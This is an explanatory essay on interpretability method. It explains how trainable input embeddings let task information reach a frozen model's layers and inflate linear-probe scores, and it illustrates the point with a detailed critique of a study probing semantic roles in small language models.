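# Adaptation effects in frozen-model probing: how trainable input embeddings can carry task information through frozen layers

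## What does probing a frozen model measure, and why train its embeddings?

Probing tests what information a trained neural network holds in its internal states. A researcher runs text through the network, collects the intermediate vectors it computes, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the text from those vectors, such as whether a word is a noun or which words answer a question. If the probe does well on text outside its training data, researchers usually conclude that the network had already learned the property in its earlier training. This conclusion requires that the network learn nothing from the probing task, so researchers freeze it, which means they hold its weights fixed while the probe trains.

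Some studies freeze most of the network but keep training the input embeddings, the vectors that represent words when they enter the network. The resulting score can come from both the earlier training and what the embeddings learned from the probing data. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) call the second contribution an "adaptation effect" in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, a study of whether small models work out who did what to whom.

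### From text to hidden states

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in where they cut: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out. Each token in the vocabulary has one row in the token embedding matrix, a lookup table, and that row is the vector with which the token enters the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the step as

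x = W[t] + p

where W[t] is the row for token t and p is a vector for its position. (Many newer models bring position in later, inside the attention step.) The table takes no account of context. "Dog" has the same row in "the dog bit the child" and in "the child bit the dog".

The transformer blocks, a stack of layers, add context. In each layer, attention lets a position take in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already at that position. The vector at a position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states for "dog" in the two sentences differ because attention has mixed in information from different neighbours. In GPT-type models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

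Pre-training sets all the weights in the embedding matrix and the blocks, usually by training the model to predict the next token over a large body of text. Here, "frozen" refers to the weights of the blocks.

### What a high score is supposed to show

The simplest probe is linear. It takes one hidden state h and computes

score = w·h + b

which means: multiply each entry of h by the matching entry of a weight vector w, add up the products, and add a constant b. With several possible labels, each label has its own w and b, and the highest score wins. Training adjusts w and b and nothing else.

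Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifier probes to every layer of a network without letting the probes influence the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. Freezing the network keeps a probe from changing what it measures, as a thermometer would if it heated the water.

Only w and b were trained on the labels, and a weighted sum of one vector's entries can do very little computing of its own. So if the scores separate nouns from verbs, h must already have contained that distinction in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) make the same argument for images in *Substance or Style*. They asked whether a frozen vision model's output still contains enough information to tell a blurred photograph from a sharp one. They note that if they had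 fine-tuned the model on that question, nobody could tell whether the original model had extracted the information or the fine-tuning had added it.

Even when the inference is sound, a high score shows only that a probe can recover the property from the hidden state, which Zhang and colleagues describe as decodability. Finding out whether the model uses the property when it produces text requires an intervention on the model.

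### When the probe does the learning

The weakness of probing is that the probe itself learns from labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which can learn to match the vector for "walk" with the label "verb" and then usually label "walk" correctly without using anything the model computed about the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a measure of this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task keeps the text and the set of labels but assigns each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because these labels contain no grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside*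 (2026) still uses this definition.

Their results on part-of-speech tagging show how little raw accuracy can reveal. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the control task shows that the larger one could have memorised nearly everything. This is the main reason the field prefers linear probes, though 71.2% on random labels suggests that they can memorise a lot too.

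The other common check is a random baseline, which trains the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* reports that several studies found a good deal of decodable information in such networks. This is because an untrained network still passes its input along in scrambled form, and a probe can often unscramble enough of it to do the task.

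*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran this comparison with 100 random copies of each network. Linear probes for positive or negative sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, a widely used transformer, but a statistical test could not distinguish the pre-trained model from the random copies at any layer. For part-of-speech tags, it could do so only at the middle layers. A third experiment kept a small model's pre-trained embeddings, randomised only the blocks, and used a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and about 38% was still recoverable after a pass through random blocks. The trained blocks did better than the random ones by the final layers, but much of the information recovered from them was already in the embeddings.

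The two checks can disagree, so it helps to have both. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network fed ELMo's word vectors. On accuracy alone, the second layer seems to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 points for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on word identity.

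Both checks are open to dispute. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike language to be a fair comparison, because a rule with no learned parameters solves them as well as any method can. The rule looks up the label a word had in the training data, and guesses the most common label if the word did not appear there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested whether control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so it also depends on the hidden states. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences.

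Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, doubt that "extracting structure" and "learning the task" are separate. They showed that a probe given a single BERT hidden state could identify the next word in the sentence 62.3% of the time at the best layer, compared with roughly 12% at the uncontextualised input layer. A probe might use this information about neighbouring words to learn a grammatical task, even if the model had never represented grammar as such. They argue that a probe score falls on a continuum between the two, and that no available baseline can determine exactly where. This is a fair criticism of strong claims about linguistic structure, but it is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that a frozen model's hidden states make a task easy to learn, which is the relevant claim when the embeddings are trained.

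### Why train the embeddings at all?

A strict probe is one for which nothing in the model trains, embeddings included. It works best when the probing text resembles the text of pre-training, and often it doesn't. Griffiths and Musolesi wanted their models to mark the words in a sentence that answer a question, and gave them both in one string:

[question] [SEP] [sentence]

For instance, the input is "Who took a walk?", then [SEP], then "The dog took a long walk in the park", and the right answer is "the dog". The question has to come first because a position can draw only on earlier ones. [SEP] is a special token that separates the question from the sentence. It came with a tokenizer built for BERT. The models were pre-trained to predict the next token in Wikipedia articles, where [SEP] never had this role, so pre-training had not made its vector a signal of that boundary.

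A strict probe might therefore fail on this input even though the same blocks handle ordinary sentences well. The format would cause the low score, but a reader would take it as a sign of missing knowledge. To avoid that, Griffiths and Musolesi left the token embedding matrix trainable.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had a similar problem. They pre-trained models on invented biographies and then probed them with inputs that held only a person's name between a starting and an ending token. They froze the blocks but allowed a low-rank update to the embeddings, because the inputs came from a different distribution. In another of their probes, however, the inputs were the biographies themselves, and the stated purpose of the update was "to accommodate the task change". That reason is weaker, because the model had already been trained on the biography format and the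 probe itself is meant to handle the new task.

The format argument also justifies less than researchers have used it for. It gives a good reason to train the vector for [SEP], but no obvious reason to retrain the vectors for "who", "dog" and "walk", which already had usable values from pre-training. A defender can answer that the whole input format, a question followed by a sentence, is new to the model, and that training a single vector may not be enough to compensate. How much each choice matters is an empirical question.

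The options differ greatly in size. A model about the size of the largest that Griffiths and Musolesi trained themselves has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, vectors of 768 numbers and 57 million weights in its blocks. Their probe has two weight vectors, one to score each position as the start of the answer and one to score it as the end. They leave out the constant b, which would raise every position's score equally without changing the ranking.

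| Set-up | [SEP] vector | Vectors for all other tokens | Blocks | Probe | Numbers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict probe | fixed | fixed | fixed | trained | 1,536 |
| Separator-only ablation | trained | fixed | fixed | trained | 2,304 |
| Probe with trainable embeddings | trained | trained | fixed | trained | about 23 million |
| Full fine-tuning | trained | trained | trained | trained | about 80 million |

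People commonly describe the setups in both the first and third rows as "a linear probe on a frozen model", but the third trains about 15,000 times as many parameters as the first. The practical difference is somewhat smaller, because only the embeddings of tokens that occur in the probing data receive a training signal, but it is still very large.

### The adaptation effect

The adaptation effect is the part of a probe score that comes from training the model's inputs on the probing task. With the same model, data and kind of probe, one can estimate it by subtraction:

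adaptation effect = score with trainable embeddings − score of the strict probe

This difference doesn't separate two processes that both raise the score but that a reader would judge quite differently. Training may make the [SEP] vector mark the boundary between question and sentence, which gives access to an ability the blocks already had. It may also shift the vector for "who" in whatever direction makes the right answers stand out, which brings in information from the labels.

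Adaptation through trainable embeddings is easy to confuse with the effect of an overpowered probe. An overpowered probe learns the task from hidden states that have not changed since pre-training, so a smaller probe is a sensible remedy. Embedding training acts before the frozen blocks and changes the hidden states themselves. Using a linear probe does not prevent this, because even a probe with very little capacity can read off a distinction that the embeddings acquired a few training steps earlier.

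Training the embeddings also differs from fine-tuning the blocks. The hidden states are h = F(E), where E is the embedded input and F is the function the blocks compute. Under a strict probe, both F and E come from pre-training. Full fine-tuning changes both. With trainable embeddings, F stays fixed, so the model gains no new operations, but E now depends on the probing labels, and so does h. The original inference assumed that only w and b depended on the labels, which is false here.

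Trainable embeddings also complicate the usual checks. A control task assigns each word a random label. Because the embedding matrix has a separate row for each token, training could store these labels almost directly in the rows, so a high control score would be unsurprising whatever the frozen blocks contained. A random baseline is easier to adapt, but the untrained network needs the same trainable embeddings as the pre-trained one. Otherwise, whatever the pre-trained model's embeddings learn from the probing data would count as a benefit of pre-training.

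## How can new embeddings change the output of layers that stay fixed?

Freezing the blocks fixes F in h = F(E), but the embedded input E can still change, and the hidden states h can change with it. The remaining questions are how training finds changes in E that help a probe many layers higher up, and how much of such a change reaches the probe.

### What one training step does

Take one token with embedding e and one hidden state h that the probe reads. Add a small vector δ to e. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that hidden states are a smooth function of the input embeddings in transformers with smooth activation functions. For a small δ, smoothness gives

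h(e + δ) ≈ h(e) + Jδ

J is the Jacobian of the frozen layers. Its entry in row i and column k is the rate at which the i-th number in h changes as the k-th number in e changes. J depends on the frozen weights and on the current input, including the other words in the sentence.

The probe's score is w·h + b, so adding δ changes the score by about

w·(Jδ) = (Jᵀw)·δ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Among all changes of the same length, the one along Jᵀw raises the score most. The probe reads hidden states along the direction w, and Jᵀw is the direction in embedding space that the frozen layers convert most effectively into movement along w.

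Gradient descent follows this direction without anyone having to look for it. Suppose the probe chooses between "+" and "−" and gives "+" the probability p. Let y be 1 if "+" is the right label and 0 if it is not. Under the standard logistic loss, a step of size η changes the embedding by

δ = η (y − p) Jᵀw

and therefore changes the score by about η (y − p) |Jᵀw|². This is positive when the right label is "+" and negative when it is "−". Unless Jᵀw is zero, a small enough step always moves the score towards the training label.

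To compute Jᵀw, the training software passes the probe's error backwards through the frozen layers. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes the same process in a frozen image-and-text model, where the error signal passes through every frozen layer before reaching the few trainable input vectors. Freezing a layer prevents updates to its weights but does not block the error signal.

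A real embedding row differs from e only in that every occurrence of the word shares it. The row for "dog" receives the sum of the updates from all the sentences that contain "dog", and updates in opposite directions cancel. A row therefore moves furthest when its word keeps occurring with the same label and when J is similar from one sentence to the next. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) provides some evidence for such similarity. It compared the Jacobians of single layers in Gemma-2-2B across inputs. A few directions dominated each Jacobian, and these directions were much alike across inputs in the early and late layers (a similarity of about 0.8), but less so in the middle layers.

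Token frequency also matters because an embedding row trains only when its token occurs. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIDE* that the most common 1% of tokens make up about 80% of the text. In a question-answering probe, [SEP] occurs in every example and a few question words occur in most of them, so their rows get far more training than the row for a rare noun.

The approximation holds only close to the starting point. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs, for each input, a matrix that reproduces the model's output almost exactly, and reports that this matrix is extremely different a short distance away in embedding space. Embeddings may well move further than that during training. Griffiths and Musolesi trained theirs with a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times the rate they used for full fine-tuning of their two largest models.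 Training accounts for the curvature by recomputing J at every step, but the Jacobian at the start is a poor predictor of where the embeddings end up.

### The routes from an embedding to the probe

Each block adds its output to the vector it received. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, accordingly write the Jacobian of one block as I + A, where I stands for the unchanged input and A for the sensitivity of whatever the block adds. A stack of blocks multiplies these terms. For two blocks,

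J = (I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁

The first term is the **residual route**, in which δ reaches the top without passing through either block. The next two terms each pass through one block, and the last passes through both.

The residual route guarantees a connection, but it is not the main path in every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the size of A was 96% of that of the whole block Jacobian in the early layers and 52% in the last ones, so the early blocks transform a change much more than they pass it along unchanged. Later blocks may also cancel what earlier ones added. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's contributions in five of seven model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, a correcting layer almost completely cancelled the previous layer's contribution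 along some directions and amplified it by about half along others. GPT-2, whose architecture Griffiths and Musolesi's models follow, did not show this pattern.

Cancellation in the frozen layers gives a probe only limited protection, because Jᵀw already accounts for it. If the layers cancel changes along a certain direction, that direction contributes nothing to Jᵀw, so gradient descent moves the embeddings only along directions that do affect the layers' output.

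Small changes to the embeddings may reach the top layer along only a few directions. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers and estimated how many independent directions carry a small change from the bottom to the top. Llama 3.1 8B had about 7 out of 4,096. A trained OLMo 3 7B had about 42, compared with about 326 before training, so an untrained network does not transmit embedding changes in the same way as a trained one. The estimate gives more weight to directions that pass strongly, so the others are not necessarily blocked. Having few directions limits how much detail a small change can carry, but it would not stop a label from getting through, because one direction is enough to separate two labels.

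The second route runs through **attention**. Attention computes three vectors from the vector x at each position, using frozen matrices:

- a query, q = W_Q x, which determines what the position takes information from;
- a key, k = W_K x, which determines how strongly other positions attend to this one;
- a value, v = W_V x, which is the content they receive.

Position i attends to position j more strongly when qᵢ·kⱼ is larger. Suppose "when" is at position j and training adds δ to its embedding row. Ignoring the rescaling before attention, the first block's score for each later position i changes from qᵢ·kⱼ to qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·(W_K δ), and the value vector at j changes by W_V δ. The query, key and value matrices stay the same, but the later positions now combine different content in different proportions.

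Attention also lets a question word influence which answer ranks highest. Griffiths and Musolesi's probe ranks the positions against each other, so a new embedding row for "when" helps only if it raises some words' scores more than others'. It can do so because qᵢ differs from word to word, and a single trainable separator can do so for the same reason.

Finally, training can **re-encode the whole input**, so that a fixed computation does a new job. A slide rule, for example, can only add lengths, but its scales place each number at its logarithm, and adding logarithms multiplies the numbers. With different scales, the same slide rule could do a different calculation. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, found something similar even in untrained transformers, where trained embeddings moved the inputs into regions where the fixed layers already computed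 the task.

Engineers rely on this when they give a finished model a new vocabulary. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) freezes everything except the input embedding rows for the new tokens, and trains those rows until the frozen layers produce internal representations close to the ones they produced for the old tokens. In *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), training only the new rows on 600 billion tokens of text was not enough, and closing the remaining gap required further training of the full model. Those rows also served as output weights, so they had more influence than a probe's input embeddings have. Both projects trained embeddings to preserve what the model could already do, but a probe's trainable embeddings can also adapt the output of the frozen layers to a new task.

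### Three words with arbitrary labels

The effect appears even in a small model with three words and random labels, where each word's embedding e is a single number. The frozen layer computes h = e + f(e) with f(e) = e, so it doubles its input. The probe labels words on one side of a threshold "+" and words on the other side "−".

| Word | Label | Embedding before | Hidden state before | Embedding after | Hidden state after |
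|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | + | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| river | − | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| coin | + | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Before training, the only "−" word lies between the two "+" words, so no threshold classifies more than two of the three correctly. The layer still doubles its input after training, so moving the embedding of "river" from 2 to 0 moves its hidden state from 4 to 0. A threshold of 1, with "+" above it, now classifies all three words correctly.

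Gradient descent finds this solution quickly. Let the probe's score be h − 1, so w = 1. The layer doubles its input, so J = 2 and Jᵀw = 2. The score for "river" starts at 3, which gives the wrong label a probability of 0.95. With a step size of 0.5, the first step lowers the embedding from 2 to about 1.05, and the second lowers it to about 0.30. This brings the hidden state to about 0.60, below the threshold of 1.

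Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a strict probe can fit many more words, but there is still a limit. A linear probe on d-dimensional vectors can fit any two-way labelling of d + 1 words, provided that the vectors are in general position (no three on a line, and so on). With more words, there are some labellings it cannot fit. When d = 1, the limit is two words, which is why the third word was a problem. With 768 dimensions, the limit is 769 words, and Griffiths and Musolesi's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens. Trainable embeddings remove the limit because each additional word has its own row, which training can move to the correct side of the probe's boundary.

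The labels in the example are random, so they form a control task. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks on the assumption that only the probe can learn them, which no longer holds when the embeddings are also trained. A researcher therefore cannot assume that the control score will be low, or reuse a low score from a strict probe on the same model. The control has to be run with trainable embeddings, as in the real task. Even then, the control score cannot rise much above the share of test words that also occurred in training because, as Hewitt and Liang noted, nothing can learn the random label of a word that is absent from the training data.

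*Probing via Prompting* uses a prefix of 200 trained vectors, attached to a frozen GPT-2, as its probe. On random part-of-speech labels, the prefix reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 48.8% for a linear probe and 69.6% for a probe with a hidden layer. With an untrained GPT-2, the prefix reached only 7.7%, slightly better than always guessing the most common label. So trained inputs can make a frozen model reproduce arbitrary labels, though in this case only when its layers were pre-trained. A prefix is only loosely comparable to embeddings. It enters at every layer, which gives it more influence, but it is the same for every sentence and has no separate row in which to store each word's label.

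### Does the identity of a word survive many layers?

The three-word model has one layer, but a large model may have thirty layers below the probe. If those layers discarded each word's identity, word-specific changes to the embeddings could not reach the probe.

In principle, hidden states preserve the identity of the input. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different inputs almost surely lead to different hidden states, both at initialisation and after any finite amount of training. The exceptions are artificial, such as two words with exactly the same embedding. They also made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two inputs with the same state. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, recovered 94% of GPT-2 prefixes exactly from hidden states.

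These results show that the information is there, but a linear probe can use it only in an accessible form. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token from its hidden state in models from several families, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The probes were very accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end. The researchers also compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that used similar words but had a different meaning. At every depth, the models placed some sentences closer to the one with similar words than to the paraphrase, though less often in the later layers.

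*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), an earlier survey of 25 models, found a steadier decline. It used linear probes to predict a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". Accuracy in English started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth, most in BERT-type models and least in the large next-token predictors. In the middle layers, accuracy was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 on the running sum that the residual connection carries, but 0.2 to 0.4 on the output of attention alone. This fits the residual route, in which a word's own vector passes up through the layers while attention adds information from neighbouring words.

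The strongest contrary evidence comes from Jaiswal and colleagues. In a model with a billion parameters, they swapped one word for another that fits the same contexts, such as "their" for "there" or "1847" for "1851", and measured the distance between the resulting hidden states. It stayed close to zero until the last few layers, and for the numbers it was still small at the end. Such pairs may be hard for a probe to tell apart, though a probe can still use a small difference if it always points in the same direction. The measurements also used the original pre-trained embeddings, whereas training the embeddings with the probe can push those of two words apart when their labels differ.

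Rizwan and colleagues' probes also had a much harder task than adaptation does, because they had to pick one token out of an entire vocabulary. A trained embedding only has to carry the label, and training selects a direction that reaches whichever layer the probe reads. The dip in the middle layers therefore suggests that adaptation may be harder there, but it doesn't show that adaptation fails.

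### Can a lookup table learn who did what to whom?

Even if word-specific changes reach the probe, they might be useless for a task that depends on the whole sentence. Griffiths and Musolesi use this point to defend their set-up. They argue that embedding adaptation alone cannot work out the roles because the embedding matrix takes no account of word order, so attention in the frozen blocks must do it.

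For the question "Who bit the child?", the defence holds. "Dog" is the right answer for "the dog bit the child", while in "the child bit the dog" the dog is the one bitten. No value of the row for "dog" can mark it as the biter in one sentence and the victim in the other, because the two sentences contain the same words. Only their order differs, and the frozen blocks have to supply it. (A shortcut remains if every question has an answer in its sentence: pick the noun that the question does not mention. Questions such as "Who bit someone?" close it.)

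But the argument depends largely on the word "alone". Suppose that pre-training produced an attention pattern that adds information about neighbouring words to each word's representation. Training on the probing labels could then adjust the embedding rows for nouns and verbs so that this pattern marks the noun before a verb more clearly. The score would reflect both the word order supplied by the frozen blocks and the marking learned from the labels.

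The defence is much weaker for "When did it happen?". In "The dog bit the child yesterday", the answer is "yesterday", even if the dog and the child swap places or "yesterday" moves to the front. Training can shift the embedding rows for "yesterday", "Monday" and "1998" to raise their scores, and shift the row for "when" so that those scores rise further when the question contains it. Attention still has to carry information from "when" to the date word, but that information only needs to show that a certain question word appeared earlier in the input, regardless of who did what to whom.

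In Griffiths and Musolesi's validation data, the answer is a time in 8.2% of the examples and a place in 5.6%. It is a theme, the person or thing acted on, in 55.8%, and an agent, the one who acts, in 20.8%. If this kind of word-matching could find only times and places, it would affect about one example in seven. But word choice also reveals some agents and themes. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the answer to "Who took a walk?" must be a person or an animal, and "dog" is the only candidate.

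One of their measurements suggests that such cues can account for part of the score. They also fitted probes to the embedding layer of their pre-trained models, before any attention and without training the embeddings on the task. These probes scored about 10 points lower than the probes on the blocks in F1, which measures word overlap between the predicted and correct answers. The best layer of the largest model reached about 31, so a probe given each word without its neighbours or the question would score roughly 20.

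## What did the semantic-role study train, freeze and find?

Griffiths and Musolesi report an F1 score of 44.7 for their largest model with its blocks frozen and its embeddings trainable. This is the study's headline result for that model, but the best strict probe on the same model scored about 31. The interpretation of the higher score depends on the task and on which weights training could change.

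### Roles as questions and answers

A semantic role is the part that someone or something plays in the event a verb describes. In "the dog bit the child", the dog is the agent and the child is the theme. Both keep their roles in "the child was bitten by the dog", although the child is now the grammatical subject. Annotation schemes usually give roles fixed labels. PropBank, the most widely used scheme, numbers them separately for each verb.

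He, Lewis and Zettlemoyer (2015), in *Question-Answer Driven Semantic Role Labeling*, replaced the role labels with questions that people without linguistic training can write. They named the scheme QA-SRL. One of their Wikipedia sentences describes how UCD, a Dublin team, won a championship "by beating St Vincents in the final". For the verb "beating", the annotators wrote "Who beat someone?" (UCD), "Who did someone beat?" (St Vincents) and "When did someone beat someone?" (in the final). Each answer consists of words from the sentence.

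The questions follow a template with seven slots and reuse a small set of words, such as "someone" and "something". The question word alone reveals much about the role. In newspaper text, He and colleagues found that about 80% of the "who" questions that matched a PropBank role asked for the agent, and about 89% of the "when" questions asked for a time.

To mark an answer, Griffiths and Musolesi's probe uses a start vector s and an end vector e, as did the answer head of Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*. If hᵢ is the hidden state at position i, the probability that the answer starts there is

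P(start = i) = exp(s·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s·hⱼ)

where the sum runs over all candidate positions. The end vector works in the same way, and BERT's prediction is the span with the highest sum of start and end scores.

Unlike BERT, which reads a sentence in both directions, Griffiths and Musolesi's models read only from left to right, a restriction that Devlin and colleagues thought could be very harmful in question answering. For example, with the question "Who bit someone?", the inputs for "The child bit the dog" and "The child was bitten by the dog" are identical up to and including "child". The hidden states up to that point are therefore the same, and the probe has to give "the child" the same scores in both sentences. Only the scores for "the dog", which comes after the verb, can reflect who bit whom. The left-to-right restriction probably lowers every score in the study, including those for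 full fine-tuning. It also makes word-level cues more valuable, because at the first noun of a sentence the model has little information besides the question and the noun itself.

An example shows how F1 gives credit for word overlap under the definition in *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark. Suppose the correct answer is "a long walk" and the probe marks "a long walk in the park". Half of the marked words belong to the answer (a precision of 0.5) and none of the answer is missing (a recall of 1), so

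F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

The study's scores are averages over all questions, multiplied by 100. A model can score well above zero while rarely marking exactly the right words, because partial overlaps also count.

### How much of each model could change?

Griffiths and Musolesi pre-trained four models, Tiny, Small, Base and Medium, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million tokens. They report sizes of 0.4, 3.2, 18.9 and 56.7 million parameters, counting only the blocks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) also left embeddings out of model size, because the relation between size and performance is much more regular without them. That is a good reason in a study of pre-training, but here the count omits the embeddings that were trained along with the probe.

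Kaplan and colleagues approximate the number of weights in the blocks of a standard transformer as

N ≈ 12 L d²

where L is the number of blocks and d is the length of the vectors. The embedding matrix has V × d weights, where V is the size of the vocabulary. For BERT, whose tokenizer the study used, the documentation of Hugging Face's *BERT* gives a default vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The weights in the table below are calculations from these formulas, and the results for the blocks agree closely with the published sizes.

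| Model | Blocks | Vector length | Frozen block weights | Trainable embedding weights | Trainable weights per frozen weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2 | 128 | 0.4 million | 3.9 million | 9.9 |
| Small | 4 | 256 | 3.1 million | 7.8 million | 2.5 |
| Base | 6 | 512 | 18.9 million | 15.6 million | 0.8 |
| Medium | 8 | 768 | 56.6 million | 23.4 million | 0.4 |

About 90% of Tiny's weights could change, so "frozen" is a strange description of it. The ratio in the last column equals V / (12 L d), so it falls as a model gets deeper and wider. Comparing the four sizes therefore also means comparing models with different proportions of frozen and trainable weights.

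The row for [SEP], which was the reason for leaving the embeddings trainable, holds only 768 of Medium's 23.4 million trainable embedding weights.

How much the embeddings could learn also depends on the number of training questions, which is unclear. Griffiths and Musolesi name the 2015 QA-SRL data, which contains 18,907 question-answer pairs, 11,318 of them for training. But they put its recall (the share of all valid question-answer pairs that the annotators found) at about 72.4%. *Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing* (FitzGerald, Michael and colleagues, 2018) gives that figure for its own collection of 265,140 pairs, and 86.6% for the 2015 data. Griffiths and Musolesi may have copied the wrong number or used the larger collection.

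Medium had about 2,000 trainable embedding weights per training question with the 2015 data and about 110 with the 2018 data, about 80% of which was for training. Many of these weights belong to words that never occur in the questions or sentences, so neither ratio measures how much the model could memorise. But the smaller 2015 dataset would leave the embeddings much more room to fit individual examples, and training could go through the data up to 30 times.

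### The main scores

The table gives the average F1 over five random seeds.

| Model | Random baseline | Frozen blocks, trainable embeddings | Full fine-tuning | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| Small | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| Base | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| Medium | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

Griffiths and Musolesi define the emergence score in the last column as

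emergence score = (frozen − random) / (full − random)

where "frozen" is the score with frozen blocks and trainable embeddings. A value of 0 means that the pre-trained blocks were no better than random ones, and a value of 1 means that freezing them cost nothing. For Medium, the calculation is

(44.7 − 26.1) / (65.8 − 26.1) = 18.6 / 39.7 ≈ 0.47

so the frozen model achieved a little under half of the improvement that full fine-tuning achieved over the random baseline.

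The emergence score falls as the models grow, even though the advantage over the random baseline rises from 12.2 points in Tiny to 18.6 in Medium. The score falls because full fine-tuning gains 21.2 points between Tiny and Medium, while the frozen condition gains only 8.3. The decline therefore means that the frozen condition achieved a smaller share of what full fine-tuning could, not that larger models learned less about roles in pre-training.

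The emergence score also includes any gain from adaptation, unless the random baseline gains just as much from its own training. Each extra point that the embeddings add to the frozen score raises the emergence score by about 0.025 in Medium and 0.049 in Tiny. Tiny's emergence score of 0.60, the highest of the four, is therefore also the most suspect, because Tiny has the most trainable weights per frozen weight and its score is the easiest to inflate.

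Medium was still improving when pre-training stopped, and its training text had only about 1.8 tokens per block weight, against the roughly 20 that Griffiths and Musolesi cite as optimal. They reasonably argue that a better-trained model might have scored higher. The five seeds show how much the results vary between training runs on QA-SRL. They probably don't show variation between pre-training runs, since the reported computing time, about 860 GPU hours for all four models, is what a single pre-training run of each size would take. Any trend with size therefore rests on four pre-trained models.

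### Two descriptions of the same probe

Griffiths and Musolesi write in their methods section that the token embeddings were trainable, but in the introduction, the results text and a figure caption they write that only the answer head was trained. The embeddings' training is confirmed in an appendix, where they acknowledge that the main probe's advantage comes from both what the blocks encode and embedding adaptation. They make a similar admission at the end of one results subsection.

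A reader of only the abstract and main results would reasonably take 44.7 for the score of a strict probe. The 18.6-point advantage over the random baseline would then seem to measure role information that hidden states gained from pre-training alone. The mistake would also distort comparisons with other studies, where a strict probe on a similar model might score lower simply because its input embeddings stayed fixed.

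It is also unclear whether the embeddings were trained in the replications on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of publicly available models. Griffiths and Musolesi write that they trained only an answer head on these models, "matching the frozen probing protocol". Either they trained only the head, which is a stricter test than the main experiment, or they matched the main protocol and trained the embeddings as well. This matters because the replications are meant to show that the findings don't depend on the four small models.

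### Decodable or emergent?

Griffiths and Musolesi distinguish decodable information, which a probe can recover from a model, from emergent information, which pre-training put there without any training on the task. The F1 scores above support the claim that role information is decodable from frozen pre-trained blocks after training has adapted their inputs. Since the random baseline scores much lower, the pre-trained blocks clearly contribute something. They might already encode roles, or they might respond to retrained embeddings in more useful ways than random blocks do. The scores alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, so they don't establish that role information is emergent.

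Griffiths and Musolesi also identified neurons that respond selectively to one role, disabled them in the pre-trained model, fine-tuned the model and measured its F1 for that role. Disabling the agent neurons lowered the agent score by 2.9 points in Tiny but raised it by 14.4 in Medium. Because fine-tuning comes after the neurons are disabled, this tests whether they help a model learn the task, not whether pre-training had already taught it roles. The results are also weak evidence because each comes from a single run, and the intact Medium model scored only 5.4 on the examples used for this test, compared with 65.8 on the full validation set. Griffiths and Musolesi note that the subsets for individual roles are smaller, but a smaller sample would not by itself explain such a large drop.

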